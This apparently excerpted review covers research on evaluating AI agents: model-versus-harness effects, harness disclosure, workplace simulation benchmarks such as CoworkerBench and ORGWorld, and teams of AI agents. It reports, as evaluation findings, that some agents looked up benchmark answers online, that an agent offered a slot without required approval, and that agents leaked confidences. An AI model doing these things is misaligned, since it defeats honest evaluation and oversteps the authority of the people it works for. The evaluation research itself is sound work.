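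Two other studies used released harnesses and tested every model in each one. In the medical experiment, the model accounted for 58% of the variance on average, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and run-to-run variation for 18%. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, such as updating business records and repairing software. The best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart for nine of the models and 39.2 points apart for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B.

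| Study | Models | Harnesses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 with similar leaderboard scores | 3, from minimal to full | HV is 7.8 times MV |
| Shi and colleagues | 8, from very small to flagship | Terminus-2 and the makers' own | Model range is 5.2 times harness range |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 open-weight models | 5 released products | HV is 0.18 to 0.64 times MV, depending on the kind of task |
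| Yao and colleagues | 10, large and small | 7 released products | HV is about 0.55 times MV, calculated from the published scores |

The choice of models and harnesses explains much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that scored between 44.6 and 45.4 on a coding leaderboard, which left little difference between models to find. They also deliberately made their harnesses unequal. Without the minimal harness, the ratio in their grid would be 3.3 instead of 7.8. Shi and colleagues included GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model that scored far below the others. The scores of their three flagship models span only 0.106, or 1.2 times the range for harnesses.

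The ratios in the other studies also depend on which models are included. On questions about long patient histories, Wang and colleagues found a ratio of 0.64 with all five models and 1.45 with only their three main ones, although the tasks and harnesses were identical. In the Harness-Bench scores, leaving out the two small models run locally raises the ratio from about 0.55 to 0.96.

Whether the model or the harness matters more therefore depends on which models are being compared. A company that has narrowed its choice to a few leading models is in a similar position to Zhang and colleagues, and may gain more from better software than from switching models. A company considering whether a very cheap model would be good enough should expect the model to matter most.

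The Harbor result also doesn't show how the GPT models would have done in another company's harness. Shi and colleagues never ran a GPT model in Claude Code or a Claude model in Codex, and their statistical model has no interaction term. The range of 0.087 is in effect the average gain of three GPT models when they moved from Terminus-2 to Codex.

### Completed work and cost

Cost also depends on the combination of model and harness, because the harness determines how often it calls the model and how much text it sends each time. Yao and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 95 cents per task in the Nanobot harness and fully completed 24.8% of the tasks, while in OpenClaw it cost 32 cents per task and fully completed 31.0%.

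The best harness can depend on what counts as success. Harness-Bench divides each task into several requirements and awards partial credit, but gives zero for a prohibited action such as disclosing sensitive data. About half the attempts on the general tasks earned at least 80% of the credit, while about a quarter earned all of it. With the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Code had the highest average score, but OpenClaw fully completed more tasks at a lower cost.

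Yao and colleagues tried to exploit the interaction between models and harnesses by choosing a separate harness for each model. They selected the harnesses on some tasks and tested the choice on others. Compared with using one harness for every model, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.5 to 2.7 points but changed the average score by no more than 0.14. Much of the apparent fit between particular models and harnesses may therefore not carry over to new tasks. The medical results suggest similar caution, since the leading harness's advantage over the runner-up was statistically distinguishable from zero in only 2 of 20 combinations of model and task type.

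Some mismatches between model and harness are real and easy to identify. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in the harness OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Goose has no tool for reading text files, so a model has to use the command line, as other models did. In a sample of 261 runs in Goose, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that did not exist, nearly all of them attempts to read a file. In other runs it reached the right decisions but never turned them into finished files. GLM-5.3-Flash, by contrast, did better in Goose than in any other harness.

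### Fixed harnesses and full grids

Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models that act as agents. Evaluators can run all the models in one fixed harness, or run every model in several harnesses and report the results for every combination.

Testing models with one fixed harness is cheaper. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, built shared software to do this and used it for 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about 40,000 dollars. They found that earlier researchers had tested four or more of these models with the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks. Most published scores therefore could not be compared like for like.

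The resulting ranking holds for the chosen harness and may not hold for another. The leaderboard includes more than one harness for some benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues cite an example from it. On a short version of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 solved 46% of the tasks in a specialised coding harness and 12% in a general-purpose one.

A fixed harness can also handle so much of a task that the choice of model barely affects the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a benchmark where agents download trade records from an unreliable service. The harness repeated failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring also checked only the format of the records, not their content, so invented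 records scored the same as correct ones.

The researchers then left those decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the true ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, eight models now scored between 0.000 and 0.974. Neither change was enough by itself, because with the old harness the models still submitted identical records, and the old scoring largely failed to penalise their mistakes. *The Double Measurement Confound* concludes that a score is evidence of a model's ability to make certain decisions only if the harness leaves those decisions to the model. Otherwise, evaluators should describe the score as the performance of the whole system.

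Testing every model in every harness shows whether the models' ranking depends on the harness. The smallest such test uses two models and two harnesses, with the same tasks, computing environment, scoring software and stopping rules throughout. The number of runs grows quickly as models and harnesses are added. Testing five models three times each takes 15 passes through a benchmark with one harness and 75 with five.

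The repeated runs are worth the expense. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once on each task, so they cannot separate interaction from chance variation between runs. In the medical study, run-to-run variation accounted for 40% of the variance on the complex data tasks, where success was rare, while the model accounted for 36%. If the study had run each combination only once, much of that variation would have looked like a difference between harnesses or a good fit between a harness and a particular model.

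Neither design replaces elicitation, because neither adapts the harness to each model. A grid of released products shows how models perform in software that people use, but some models may not be well suited to any of that software.

### Disclosing the harness

Most evaluators will not run a full grid, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every agent score come with a seven-part "Harness Card". The right-hand column shows a shortened card for the full harness in their experiment.

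| Part | What the evaluator discloses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, and its limits | An isolated container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tools | Which tools it has, and how they report errors | Only tools relevant to the task, with structured error messages |
| Context | How much history the model sees, and in what form | Up to 32,000 tokens, with older steps summarised |
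| Scheduling | When it retries, goes back or stops | Up to three attempts, and a return to an earlier state after some errors |
| Observability | What it records | Full logs and the last ten saved states |
| Verification | What it checks | Each step, the final output and signs of repeated actions |
| Governance | What it may do, and when a person must approve | A list of permitted tools |

The product's name alone would not identify what was tested. Claude Code updated itself several times during the medical study. Wang and colleagues also had to change some default settings to make the tasks feasible, including one in ZeroClaw that removed the model's tools after about 11 rounds of use. Gorinova and colleagues would also require the exact versions of the test environment and dataset, and at least one comparison in which the submitter changes something other than the model.

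Kapoor and colleagues show that the logs matter as well, because they reveal problems that a list of settings would not. They used a language model to search the logs of their runs and found that one harness for an airline customer-service benchmark had leaked test data, so they discarded its results. They also found that some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online and others had booked flights with the wrong credit card.

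A card does not show how much each component contributed to a score. If two systems differ in their model and in five of the seven parts, a reader can see that the comparison is unfair but cannot correct it. Developers could also try many harnesses and publish only the best result, with an accurate card. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure may not prevent this, and that companies have commercial reasons to differentiate their harnesses.

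### A model in its maker's own harness

A developer can train a model to work with the tools and conventions of the developer's own harness. What the model learns this way is in its weights, so it belongs to the model rather than the harness. If the training makes the model and harness fit together unusually well, the benefit appears as an interaction between the two. A comparison in that harness is no longer neutral between the developer's model and its competitors.

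The evidence for such a home advantage is mixed. Shi and colleagues selected 82 especially difficult tasks, on which GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20.7% in Claude Code and 15.9% in Terminus-2. Six models from other developers did no better on average in Claude Code than in Terminus-2. This pattern fits a home advantage, but the gain for Claude Opus 4.8 amounts to four tasks in a single run. The six other models also solved fewer than 10% of the tasks in either harness, so they may have been too weak to benefit from better software. Terminus-2 also lacks built-in image and web tools, which would hold back a strong model regardless of how it was trained.

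Other results suggest the opposite. Anthropic's own Claude Code scored lowest of the nine harnesses for Claude Opus 4.6 on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. On general tasks in Harness-Bench, OpenAI's Codex ranked sixth of seven harnesses for two of the three GPT-5.6 models and fifth for the other, but it ranked first for two of the three models on a separate set of 26 tasks involving images and other media.

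A proper test would measure how much the maker's model improves when it moves from a neutral harness to the maker's own, and compare that with how much equally strong competitors improve when they make the same move. Until someone does this on enough tasks, a score from a maker's own harness is best reported as a score for that product. The score is the right figure for a company that intends to use the product, but a doubtful guide for one that plans to connect the model to its own software.

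### A product that uses several models

Some products send each request to one of several models, for example to save money on easy questions. Suppose a retailer's chat service sends 80 of every 100 complaints to a small model, which gets 90% of them right, and the 20 hardest to a large model, which gets 70% right. The service handles 86% of complaints correctly, which is neither model's success rate. The small model's higher rate does not show that it is better, because it received easier complaints. If the share of hard complaints doubles after Christmas and both models' success rates stay the same, the service's result falls to 82% although no part of the service has changed.

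The application still works as the unit of evaluation here, but there is no single model to credit with the score. An evaluator can treat the component that chooses between the models as part of the application, whether it is a trained network or a few hand-written rules. To find out what that component contributes, the retailer could give all the complaints to each model in turn and compare the results and costs with those of the combined service. To test a new harness while holding "the model" fixed, an evaluator would have to hold the whole set of models fixed.

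Evaluators may also be testing several models without knowing it. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without changing the name customers use to access it. They also warn that OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, can by default supply differently compressed versions of a model under one name. An evaluator who cannot tell which weights produced each response can report only how the service performed on the dates of the test.

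Gorinova and colleagues distinguish the harness around a single agent from a "system harness", which breaks a larger goal into tasks and assigns them to one or more agents. The retailer's service does not do this, since each complaint goes to one model and the models do not depend on each other's work. Once agents with different roles pass work to each other, the application contains an AI organisation.

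### Whether the separation is artificial

A more basic objection is that dividing the credit between a model and its harness is a mistake, because users only ever use them together. Zhang, Xu and colleagues reply that this is true of deployed products, which developers should improve as a whole. But people also use benchmark scores to choose between models, and for that they need to know what would happen if they changed only the model.

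The objection is right about a single score. Asking how much of a 65.5% success rate the model contributed is like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width, which has no answer because the area is width multiplied by length. But it does make sense to ask whether the areas in a collection of rectangles differ mainly because of their widths or their lengths. The answer depends on the collection, just as the studies above give different answers for different sets of models and harnesses. The 58% that Wang and colleagues attribute to the model is a share of the variance among 25 combinations, not the share of the work that the model does.

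Developers also make this separation whenever they upgrade a model and leave the rest of an application alone. They can measure the effect of the upgrade by running both versions on the same tasks. How far the result applies to other applications depends on the interaction between the model and the harness. If the interaction is small, the new model should bring a similar improvement in most harnesses. If it is large, as it was relative to the model effects in the three-by-three grid, one model can be called better than another only for a specified harness.

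## AI agents tested inside an organisation

In the experiments on harnesses, each agent started with a stated task and access to the files and tools it needed. Employees often have to get information from a colleague or approval from a manager first. Researchers have begun to test agents under such conditions in simulated workplaces, where language models or prepared scripts play the colleagues.

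The agent is still the unit of analysis in these tests, and the simulated company is only the setting. The tests don't measure whether the company makes a profit. A good result supports a claim about how the agent works with other people, but it doesn't show whether a company that used such agents would do better.

### Technical and organisational difficulty

Barres and colleagues distinguish two sources of difficulty. Technical difficulty is how hard a task is for someone who already has the goal, the inputs and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty is the added difficulty when other people hold some of these.

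Their example of the human resources employee who needs service dates after a merger is difficult mainly for organisational reasons, since recording a date is easy once the employee has established which one is right. A service date is the day from which a company counts an employee's length of service. One member of staff might have joined the acquired firm in 2012, left in 2015 and returned in 2017. The handbook counts only unbroken service, the merger agreement credits all earlier years, and the benefits administrator has another date on file. An outside consultant may know why, and former employees may remember whether the gap was really unpaid leave. The human resources employee can't forward everything to everyone because of confidentiality, and with a deadline close, the choice of whom to ask first also matters.

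Either kind of difficulty can occur without the other. An engineer solving a complex problem from a complete specification faces only the technical kind. A nurse giving a routine dose of medication faces mostly the organisational kind, because a physician must first order the dose and a pharmacist must check it. Designing a clinical trial is difficult in both ways.

The boundary depends on how one describes the task. If the task is "find out the service date", then questioning the consultant is part of the task. Evaluators can avoid this argument by giving an agent everything it needs in some runs and making it obtain the same things from colleagues in others. The difference in success is the organisational difficulty for that agent. *SWE-CoWork* (2026) comes close to this experiment for programming. Supplying all the requirements at the start raised the share of tests passed by about 16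 percentage points for two models, but they completed no more of the assignments in full.

### Six features of organisational work

Barres and colleagues use organisation theory to divide organisational difficulty into six dimensions. The workplace cases in the table are invented, except for the service dates.

| Dimension | What it covers | Workplace case |
|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | How the task depends on other activities | Payroll cannot run until each department has entered its overtime |
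| Information | Who holds the necessary knowledge, and whether the sources agree | The handbook and the merger agreement imply different service dates |
| Authority | Who may request, decide, approve or override | An engineer has chosen a part, but finance must approve the purchase |
| Timing | When things must happen, and in what order | The only person who can sign a contract is on a flight until an hour before the deadline |
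| Incentives | Whether people want the same outcome, and what they stand to gain or lose | Sales has promised fast delivery, but the warehouse manager has to keep overtime down |
| Change | Whether conditions stay the same while the work is under way | A customer doubles an order after the parts have arrived |

Each dimension takes several forms, and some require more coordination than others. Two regional sales teams can work separately while their results add up to one total. On an assembly line, each station needs the output of the one before. An architect and a structural engineer depend on each other, so they have to keep adjusting their plans. Formal authority can also differ from real control. A director may have the right to approve a design but always sign what the chief engineer recommends, which gives the engineer much of the real control.

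### How many benchmarks include these features

The survey by Barres and colleagues covered 522 prominent benchmarks from three sources. The researchers took 106 from the indexes of Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, another organisation that tracks AI models. They took 321 from papers that leading conferences had selected for an award or a prominent presentation between 2023 and 2026, and 166 that at least two of five large AI developers had reported for their flagship models. Some benchmarks came from more than one source, so these counts add up to more than 522.

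A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then read the paper or web page for each benchmark and coded every dimension at one of three levels. It had to support each positive code with an exact quotation.

| Level | What the benchmark's authors do | Example for authority | Benchmarks with at least one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | Refer to the dimension anywhere in the paper | The introduction remarks that office workers often need approval | 312 (60%) |
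| Claim | Make it part of the tasks, environment or grading | One task requires a manager's approval | 118 (23%) |
| Measure | Report separate results for it | The paper compares success with and without the need for approval | 81 (16%) |

Among benchmarks published between January and October 2026, 33% (42 of 129) claimed at least one dimension, compared with 1 of 49 published before 2023. Part of the rise may be due to recent versions of the indexes favouring benchmarks for agents.

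Even benchmarks that claim to cover a dimension often cover little of it. Information is the most commonly claimed dimension, with 66 benchmarks, but only four of these require knowledge held by colleagues. More often, the agent has to reconcile contradictory documents it already has. All 27 benchmarks that claim to cover authority use formal authority, and 11 of them reduce it to a written policy. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use real professional work but claim none of the six dimensions, because the agent works alone and already has the relevant materials.

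The 23% figure is based on descriptions in papers, because Claude did not read the tasks themselves. The quotations make it unlikely that Claude invented features, but it could have missed or misread some. The figure also depends on counting only prominent benchmarks. Among 523 conference papers that looked organisational or were based on games, 77% claimed at least one dimension. This suggests that a number of benchmarks with organisational content exist but get less attention.

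Two of the survey's four authors, Victor Barres and Aden Barton, work for Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to help train and test AI models. The survey identifies a gap in the market for benchmarks, and later that month a Mercor team that included both of them published a benchmark to fill it. The four authors published their definitions and prompts, though, so other researchers can repeat the coding.

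### A simulated day at work

Xu, Song and colleagues released TheAgentCompany, the forerunner of the newer benchmarks, in 2024. An agent works as an employee of a simulated software company with internal websites, code repositories, a chat tool and simulated colleagues. In one task, the agent has to persuade a colleague to reduce a request. *WorkWorlds* (2026) points out that each task creates or resets its own environment, so the company has no operational history for the agent to deal with.

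In *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala et al. (2026) tried to make the agent's colleagues more than sources of information. Each of the benchmark's 100 tasks is a working day in one of 60 occupations. The agent starts the day knowing its position, name and email address, and has a folder of the sort of material a new employee would get, such as the firm's handbook. Its work comes from requests, not an assigned task. Some requests are already in its inbox, and others arrive during the day by email, chat or calendar.

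The 100 tasks include 482 simulated colleagues in total, each with a role, some authority and goals that may conflict with the agent's. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a fast and cheap language model, plays all of them. It generates their words and actions, while ordinary software controls when they act. A colleague acts only when something the agent has sent or changed reaches them, or when the task's script calls on them. After each run, the software checks whether the scripted events happened as planned. If they did not, the researchers discard the run.

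Each of the agent's turns counts as 30 simulated seconds, however long the model actually takes. A slow model therefore gets as many turns before a deadline as a fast one, and an agent that misses a deadline has done things in the wrong order or taken too many steps.

In one task the agent is the programming director of a television station, and a network broadcast has displaced a local show. The agent has to update the listings and tell several colleagues. The affected advertiser will want a replacement slot, but the agent may not offer one until the sales manager has agreed in writing. The agent can learn this from the advertiser's contract, which is among its files. In three runs, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, the strongest model tested, passed all 12 checks once and offered the advertiser a slot without approval twice. In one of those two runs it tried to withdraw the offer after the advertiser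 had already received the email.

The benchmark has 566 such checks, of which 28.6% forbid an action and the rest require one. Before using a task, the researchers confirmed that a correct workday passed every check and that about seven deliberately wrong ones failed the checks meant to catch them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also grades the runs and must quote evidence for each verdict. An agent passes a day only if it passes every check.

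### What the agents got right and wrong

Barres, Mekala and colleagues tested eleven models, nine of them at two levels of reasoning effort, and ran each configuration three times on every task. All the models had the same system prompt and tools, so the harness was fixed across the comparison. The table shows some of the 20 configurations.

| Model, at its highest tested effort | Days passed in a single run | Passed in all three runs | Passed in at least one of three | Cost per run |
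|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra 6.2 | 68.2% | 50.0% | 84.0% | $2.28 |
| Fable 5.2 | 57.3% | 36.0% | 81.0% | $7.54 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.3% | 40.0% | 69.0% | $1.38 |
| Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 24.0% | 71.0% | $2.55 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 | 17.7% | 5.4% | 35.5% | $0.09 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 13.7% | 3.0% | 28.0% | $0.08 |

Astra's lead over Fable and Gemini was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Its results were also inconsistent. On about a third of the tasks, it passed in some runs and failed in others, and for half of those tasks, a failing run included something the agent was not supposed to do.

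These percentages do not show how often an agent would handle an ordinary day correctly. Coding agents generated 3,354 candidate tasks, and the researchers accepted 100 after filtering and revision. Those 100 exclude any day that all four models used in the selection handled correctly every time. The selection may also favour models outside those four.

The results are more informative when broken down by type of check. A model coded each check as technical if the agent could pass it alone with what it had, and as organisational if the right action depended on the agent's relationship to other people. One of the researchers then reviewed the codes. Agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks, 61.3% of the organisational checks on discretion and fairness, such as keeping a colleague's confidence, and 76.3% of the other organisational checks. The strongest agents passed all the technical checks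 on 79% of the failed days that had both types.

The agents' most common failure of discretion was to reveal information in the way they refused to share it. For example, a colleague might ask whether a project is about to be cancelled, and an agent that answers "I can't discuss the cancellation yet" would confirm that it is.

The standard behind the checks came from people, and most of the models that judged the runs were more lenient. The researchers showed five of the tested models a set of completed runs, but not the checks, and asked whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the runs that the official grader had failed. For the television task, the models approved both runs with the unauthorised offer every time they read them. Fable 5.2 described the offer and concluded that scheduling the slot was up to the director.

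The checks do not appear to be too strict. Two reviewers read 99 of the 100 tasks and their runs, and a separate quality-control team rated 501 of 562 checks fair. The researchers then revised the tasks again. In a sample of 150 runs, human reviewers agreed with the official grader on about 95% of verdicts. In all eight disagreements, the grader had passed a run that the reviewers failed, so the published scores are more likely to be slightly too high than too low.

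### Professionals in the agent's place

Barres, Mekala and colleagues also recruited 54 professionals to take the agent's place. They used the same checks to grade 186 of the participants' workdays across 27 tasks. Participants had an AI assistant on 126 of those workdays. The average agent's pass rate was 26 percentage points higher than the participants' on technical checks and 21 points higher on organisational checks other than those on discretion. On discretion and fairness, the agent led by 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −11 to 15, so the comparison does not show which was better. The top configuration of Astra 6.2 scored higher than the participants in every category.

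The comparison put the human participants at a disadvantage. They were new to the company and worked against a clock that ran eight times faster than real time, while an agent's turn took 30 simulated seconds however much it read. Participants working alone passed only 6.2% of their days. Of the 286 missed checks that they explained, they said they would, or probably would, have met 204 in their own jobs. The study therefore compares agents with hurried newcomers and provides little evidence of how they would compare with experienced staff.

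The tie on discretion is also hard to interpret. A participant cannot reveal a secret in an email they never send, so unfinished work may have prevented some mistakes, though haste may have caused others. A fairer test would give people several days to get to know the company and then a normal working day, and would compare only situations in which both the person and the agent responded.

### ORGWorld

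*ORGWorld* (Wong and colleagues, 2026), released in December, puts more weight on managing several pieces of work at once. The agent works a nine-hour day in each of 56 simulated companies, with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. It deals with routine requests while running a project across several departments. Only colleagues can complete some parts of the project, so the agent has to ask them early enough. It must also follow company procedure at each step. New events during the day may change what is most urgent.

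Software checks the business results, the deadlines and whether the agent did anything prohibited. The agent solves a day only if it completes every required responsibility and takes no prohibited action. Of 18 models, Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days (39 of 56 companies) and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4% (31 of 56). Thirteen models solved fewer than 20%. The all-or-nothing rule probably widens these gaps, because a model that is slightly less reliable at each step has many chances to fail during a day.

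The results of ORGWorld and CoworkerBench are not directly comparable, although Gemini 4 Carbon scored about 55% on both. According to Barres, Mekala and colleagues, the coworkers in ORGWorld speak lines that the designers wrote, and their interests do not conflict with the agent's. The scripted lines remove one source of random variation, which makes the test easier to repeat. ORGWorld also checks records with software, which avoids the errors a language model might make as grader. But such software could not easily detect whether an email hinted at a secret, and scripted lines cannot respond to everything an agent might write. ORGWorld is therefore probably the more dependable test of whether the work got done, while CoworkerBench covers more of how the agent treated people.

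### Whether simulated colleagues can stand in for people

Most of the evidence on simulated people concerns customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people, all playing the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same agent. The models behaved more alike and were more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start, objected less when the conversation went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found that simulated users were more polite and more likely to ask questions, and warned that they may imitate some groups of people better than others.

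Such differences can make an agent look more capable than it is. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that Naous and colleagues trained models on real conversations to behave more like human users, and that assistants did substantially worse when talking to these models. Coworkers who answer every message promptly and patiently would make a workplace test too easy in the same way.

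CoworkerBench partly guards against this by giving colleagues goals of their own and reasons to press the agent or refuse it. The researchers also had three agents repeat 30 tasks with colleagues played in turn by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3.1 and Astra 6.2, and no agent's score changed significantly. This suggests that scores don't depend heavily on which of these models plays the colleagues, but all three could be too patient in the same way. With only 30 tasks, the test could also have missed moderate changes.

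In the study with professionals, the participants took the agent's place and dealt with the simulated colleagues. They rated the realism of the simulated days at 3.8 out of 5 on average, which is useful evidence about the situations. But this study did not test the agents with people in the colleagues' roles either.

A single simulated day also leaves out some of the ways colleagues differ from customers. Colleagues remember who let them down last month, and they have unwritten rules about what to ask in public. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) followed an AI agent that worked with several teams in a large technology company. The staff had to renegotiate tacit rules about how they worked together, what kind of colleague the agent was, and whom to trust with what. A benchmark cannot test an agent on rules that the benchmark's designers have not written down or that people make up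 only after the agent arrives.

The most direct evidence would come from running the same tasks with people as the colleagues. Several agents should take part, and the people should not know which one they are dealing with. The researchers could then compare three things with the simulated runs:

- If the success rates match, a simulated score is a fair estimate of how the agent would do with people on those tasks.
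- If only the ranking of the agents matches, the simulation can help a company choose an agent but not decide whether the agent is good enough.
- If agents fail different checks with people, the overall scores may agree by accident.

Testing several agents matters because a simulated user may favour one of them. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) deliberately biased simulated users to give a chosen agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of four existing methods for checking simulators detected the bias.

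Using human colleagues would be expensive, since a CoworkerBench task has nearly five colleagues on average, but a sample of tasks would be enough to check the rest. Even a perfect match would cover only one day in a small company. To find out whether the scores predict behaviour at work, researchers would have to follow agents in real teams for some months and count events such as unauthorised promises. Without such evidence, the scores are better suited to finding weaknesses and comparing agents than to estimating how often an agent would fail in a particular office.

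### Whether organisational skill is separate from general capability

Barres and colleagues argue that technical and organisational capability are distinct, so models can improve at one without improving at the other. The lower pass rates on organisational checks do not establish this. Most pupils do worse on long division than on addition, but the same pupils may be best at both. If the two capabilities are distinct, models that are better at technical work should not reliably be better at organisational work.

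Epoch AI's index of general capability is made largely of tests without colleagues, but it predicts quite well how an agent will do among simulated colleagues. For nine models, the correlation between the index and the CoworkerBench score was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This counts against the idea that organisational skill as a whole is independent of general capability.

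Barres, Mekala and colleagues found one exception, which was keeping confidences. The 36 checks that test this had a correlation of only 0.30 with the index over 15 models, compared with 0.87 for the other 530 checks, more than half of which are also organisational. Finding the right person, keeping people informed and waiting for approval seem to improve with general capability, while keeping secrets is much less closely related to it.

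Stronger models keep more secrets, but they improve less on this than on other checks. The three weakest configurations failed 48.2% of the checks on confidences and the three strongest failed 31.4%, a reduction of about a third. On all other checks, the failure rate fell from 28.2% for the weakest three to 8.3% for the strongest three, or by about 70%.

A low correlation can also come from an unreliable measurement. The observed correlation is roughly

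r(observed) ≈ r(true) × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no noise. The researchers compared the models' results on one half of the tasks with those on the other half and found a reliability of 0.74 for the checks on confidences. If the index has no noise at all, a true correlation of 1 would appear as about 0.86. The observed 0.30 corresponds to a true value of about 0.35, so noise in the checks explains little of the gap.

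A bigger problem is that there were only 15 models. With so few, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly −0.25 to 0.70, so there could be no true relationship or a fairly strong one. The difference between 0.30 and 0.87 was statistically significant, even after the researchers allowed for having picked this capability out of 22. But the difference fell to 0.31 and was no longer significant when they left out the four models used to select the tasks and the newer versions of two of them. The 36 checks come from only 27 tasks, and human reviewers and the grader agreed least on these checks.

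Keeping a secret may not be a capability in the usual sense, because an agent may understand that something is secret and still reveal it. Barres and colleagues therefore separate an agent's ability to find its way around an organisation from its conduct, which is whether it respects decision rights, confidentiality and other rules while it works. Conduct resembles the propensities described earlier, such as caution, in that more is not always better. For example, an agent that refused to share any information would keep every secret but would be useless as a colleague.

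The results for reasoning effort fit this distinction. When models reasoned for longer, they failed to do something required 30% less often, but did something forbidden only 10% less often. Part of this gap may arise because models failed the two kinds of check at different rates to begin with. The improvements differed by only 2.6 percentage points, and one of two tests of that difference fell just short of significance.

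A stronger test of whether the skills are separate would give many models the same technical tasks in two versions, one that supplies everything needed and one in which colleagues hold some of the information and authority. If the models ranked differently in the two versions, and the ranking changed in the same way on a new set of tasks, technical ability alone could not explain the results. If training improved a model's handling of confidential information without improving its other scores, or the reverse, the two would be separable in practice, even if they tend to rise together in current models.

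## Organisations made of AI agents

CoworkerBench and ORGWorld placed one agent in a simulated company and judged that agent. Evaluators can also test a group of agents as a whole. This can show more than tests of each member when the group's success depends on how the members divide the work and pass it on, so that the same members might fail under another arrangement. Such a group has a capability of its own in a stronger sense than four people lifting a piano. None of the four could lift it alone, but anyone who knew each person's strength could have predicted that they could lift it together.

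### A navigation team

The best-known study of such a group is Edwin Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist, observed the navigation team of a US Navy ship. Close to land, the team worked out the ship's position every few minutes:

1. Sailors on the two sides of the ship sighted landmarks and measured their bearings.
2. They reported the bearings by telephone to a recorder, who wrote them in a log.
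3. A plotter drew each bearing as a line on the chart. The crossing point of the lines was the ship's position.
4. The plotter estimated where the ship would be a few minutes later, and the team chose the next landmarks.

Hutchins concluded that a ship's navigation team, together with its instruments and records, carried out a computation, and that the team's cognitive properties differed from those of any member. The plotter can find the ship's position without seeing a landmark, using bearings measured by sailors who may not know where the ship is. The team also relies on a chart made by surveyors whom the crew never met.

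A skilled navigator could do all these jobs alone, and on the open sea that may be enough. Near a harbour, one person would be too slow, but the team can find the ship's position every few minutes. A claim about a group's capability should therefore state the time allowed.

Hutchins also described how the ship lost power on its way into harbour and the gyrocompass failed. The team then had to work out each bearing by adding several numbers. At first they did the sums in varying ways and made mistakes. Over a few dozen bearings, they settled into a stable division of the arithmetic that none of them had planned.

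### The replacement test

Both abilities belonged to the group, but navigation would probably have survived a change of crew better than the improvised arithmetic. Sailors leave navy ships all the time, and the crew can still navigate because the posts, log, charts and procedures stay. The arithmetic existed only in the habits of the people who had worked it out.

This suggests a way to test whether a group's ability depends on its particular members, which is to replace them with others of similar competence while keeping the roles, records and routines. If the group can still do the work, the ability does not depend on those members.

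But the newcomers might have done just as well without the inherited structure, so a second group of newcomers has to attempt the same work without it. The difference in performance between the two groups measures what the structure has retained. Replacing everyone at once is a stricter test than replacing one member at a time, because nobody is left to teach the newcomers. On Hutchins's ship, sailors learned the junior posts before the senior ones, so much of the knowledge passed from person to person.

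AI agents make the test easier in one way, since an experimenter can delete an agent's memory completely. But a "new" agent that runs on the same model still has everything the model learned in training, so the experimenter also has to change the model to show that the ability does not depend on it.

### Relic's four kinds of capability

In the Relic study, Du and colleagues distinguish four kinds of capability by where each is located. The third column applies the distinction to Hutchins's ship.

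| Capability | What it covers | On the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Model | What the trained model can do | A sailor's eyesight and arithmetic |
| Agent | What the model can do with tools, memory and a loop for acting | A sailor with a sighting instrument |
| Collaborative | What a temporary team can do together | The improvised arithmetic |
| Organisational | What shared structure retains, whatever the private histories of the members who created it | The posts, the log and the routine for finding the position |

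Relic is an attempt to create the organisational kind. When the same problem keeps recurring, any of the eight agents on the software team can propose a rule. A rule specifies when it applies, who is responsible, what evidence they must supply and what happens if they don't. To be adopted, it needs at least two supporters and two approvals. Software then builds the adopted rule into the working environment, where it affects which tasks have priority, who must review a change and which changes the system accepts. If a proposal has been stuck for 24 steps, the software can supply missing approvals, so the agents do not govern themselves entirely.

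In one run of 336 steps, agents kept changing the interfaces between parts of the program without checking that the parts still fitted together. A member proposed an interface review at step 12, and the team adopted it at step 21 and amended it twice. The rule applied 211 times, to 12 proposed sets of changes, 11 of which eventually entered the shared version.

### Whether the ability stays in the structure

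Du and colleagues compared Relic with a team that had the same models, tools and way of choosing actions but could not create rules. Relic completed 19.8% of the "contracts", which are bundles of tests that must all pass, and the other team completed 14.1% (95% confidence interval for the difference: 3.0 to 8.6 percentage points). In a separate test with Claude Opus 4.6, teams completed 22.2% of the contracts when the software enforced their rules and 15.0% when the rules existed only as text.

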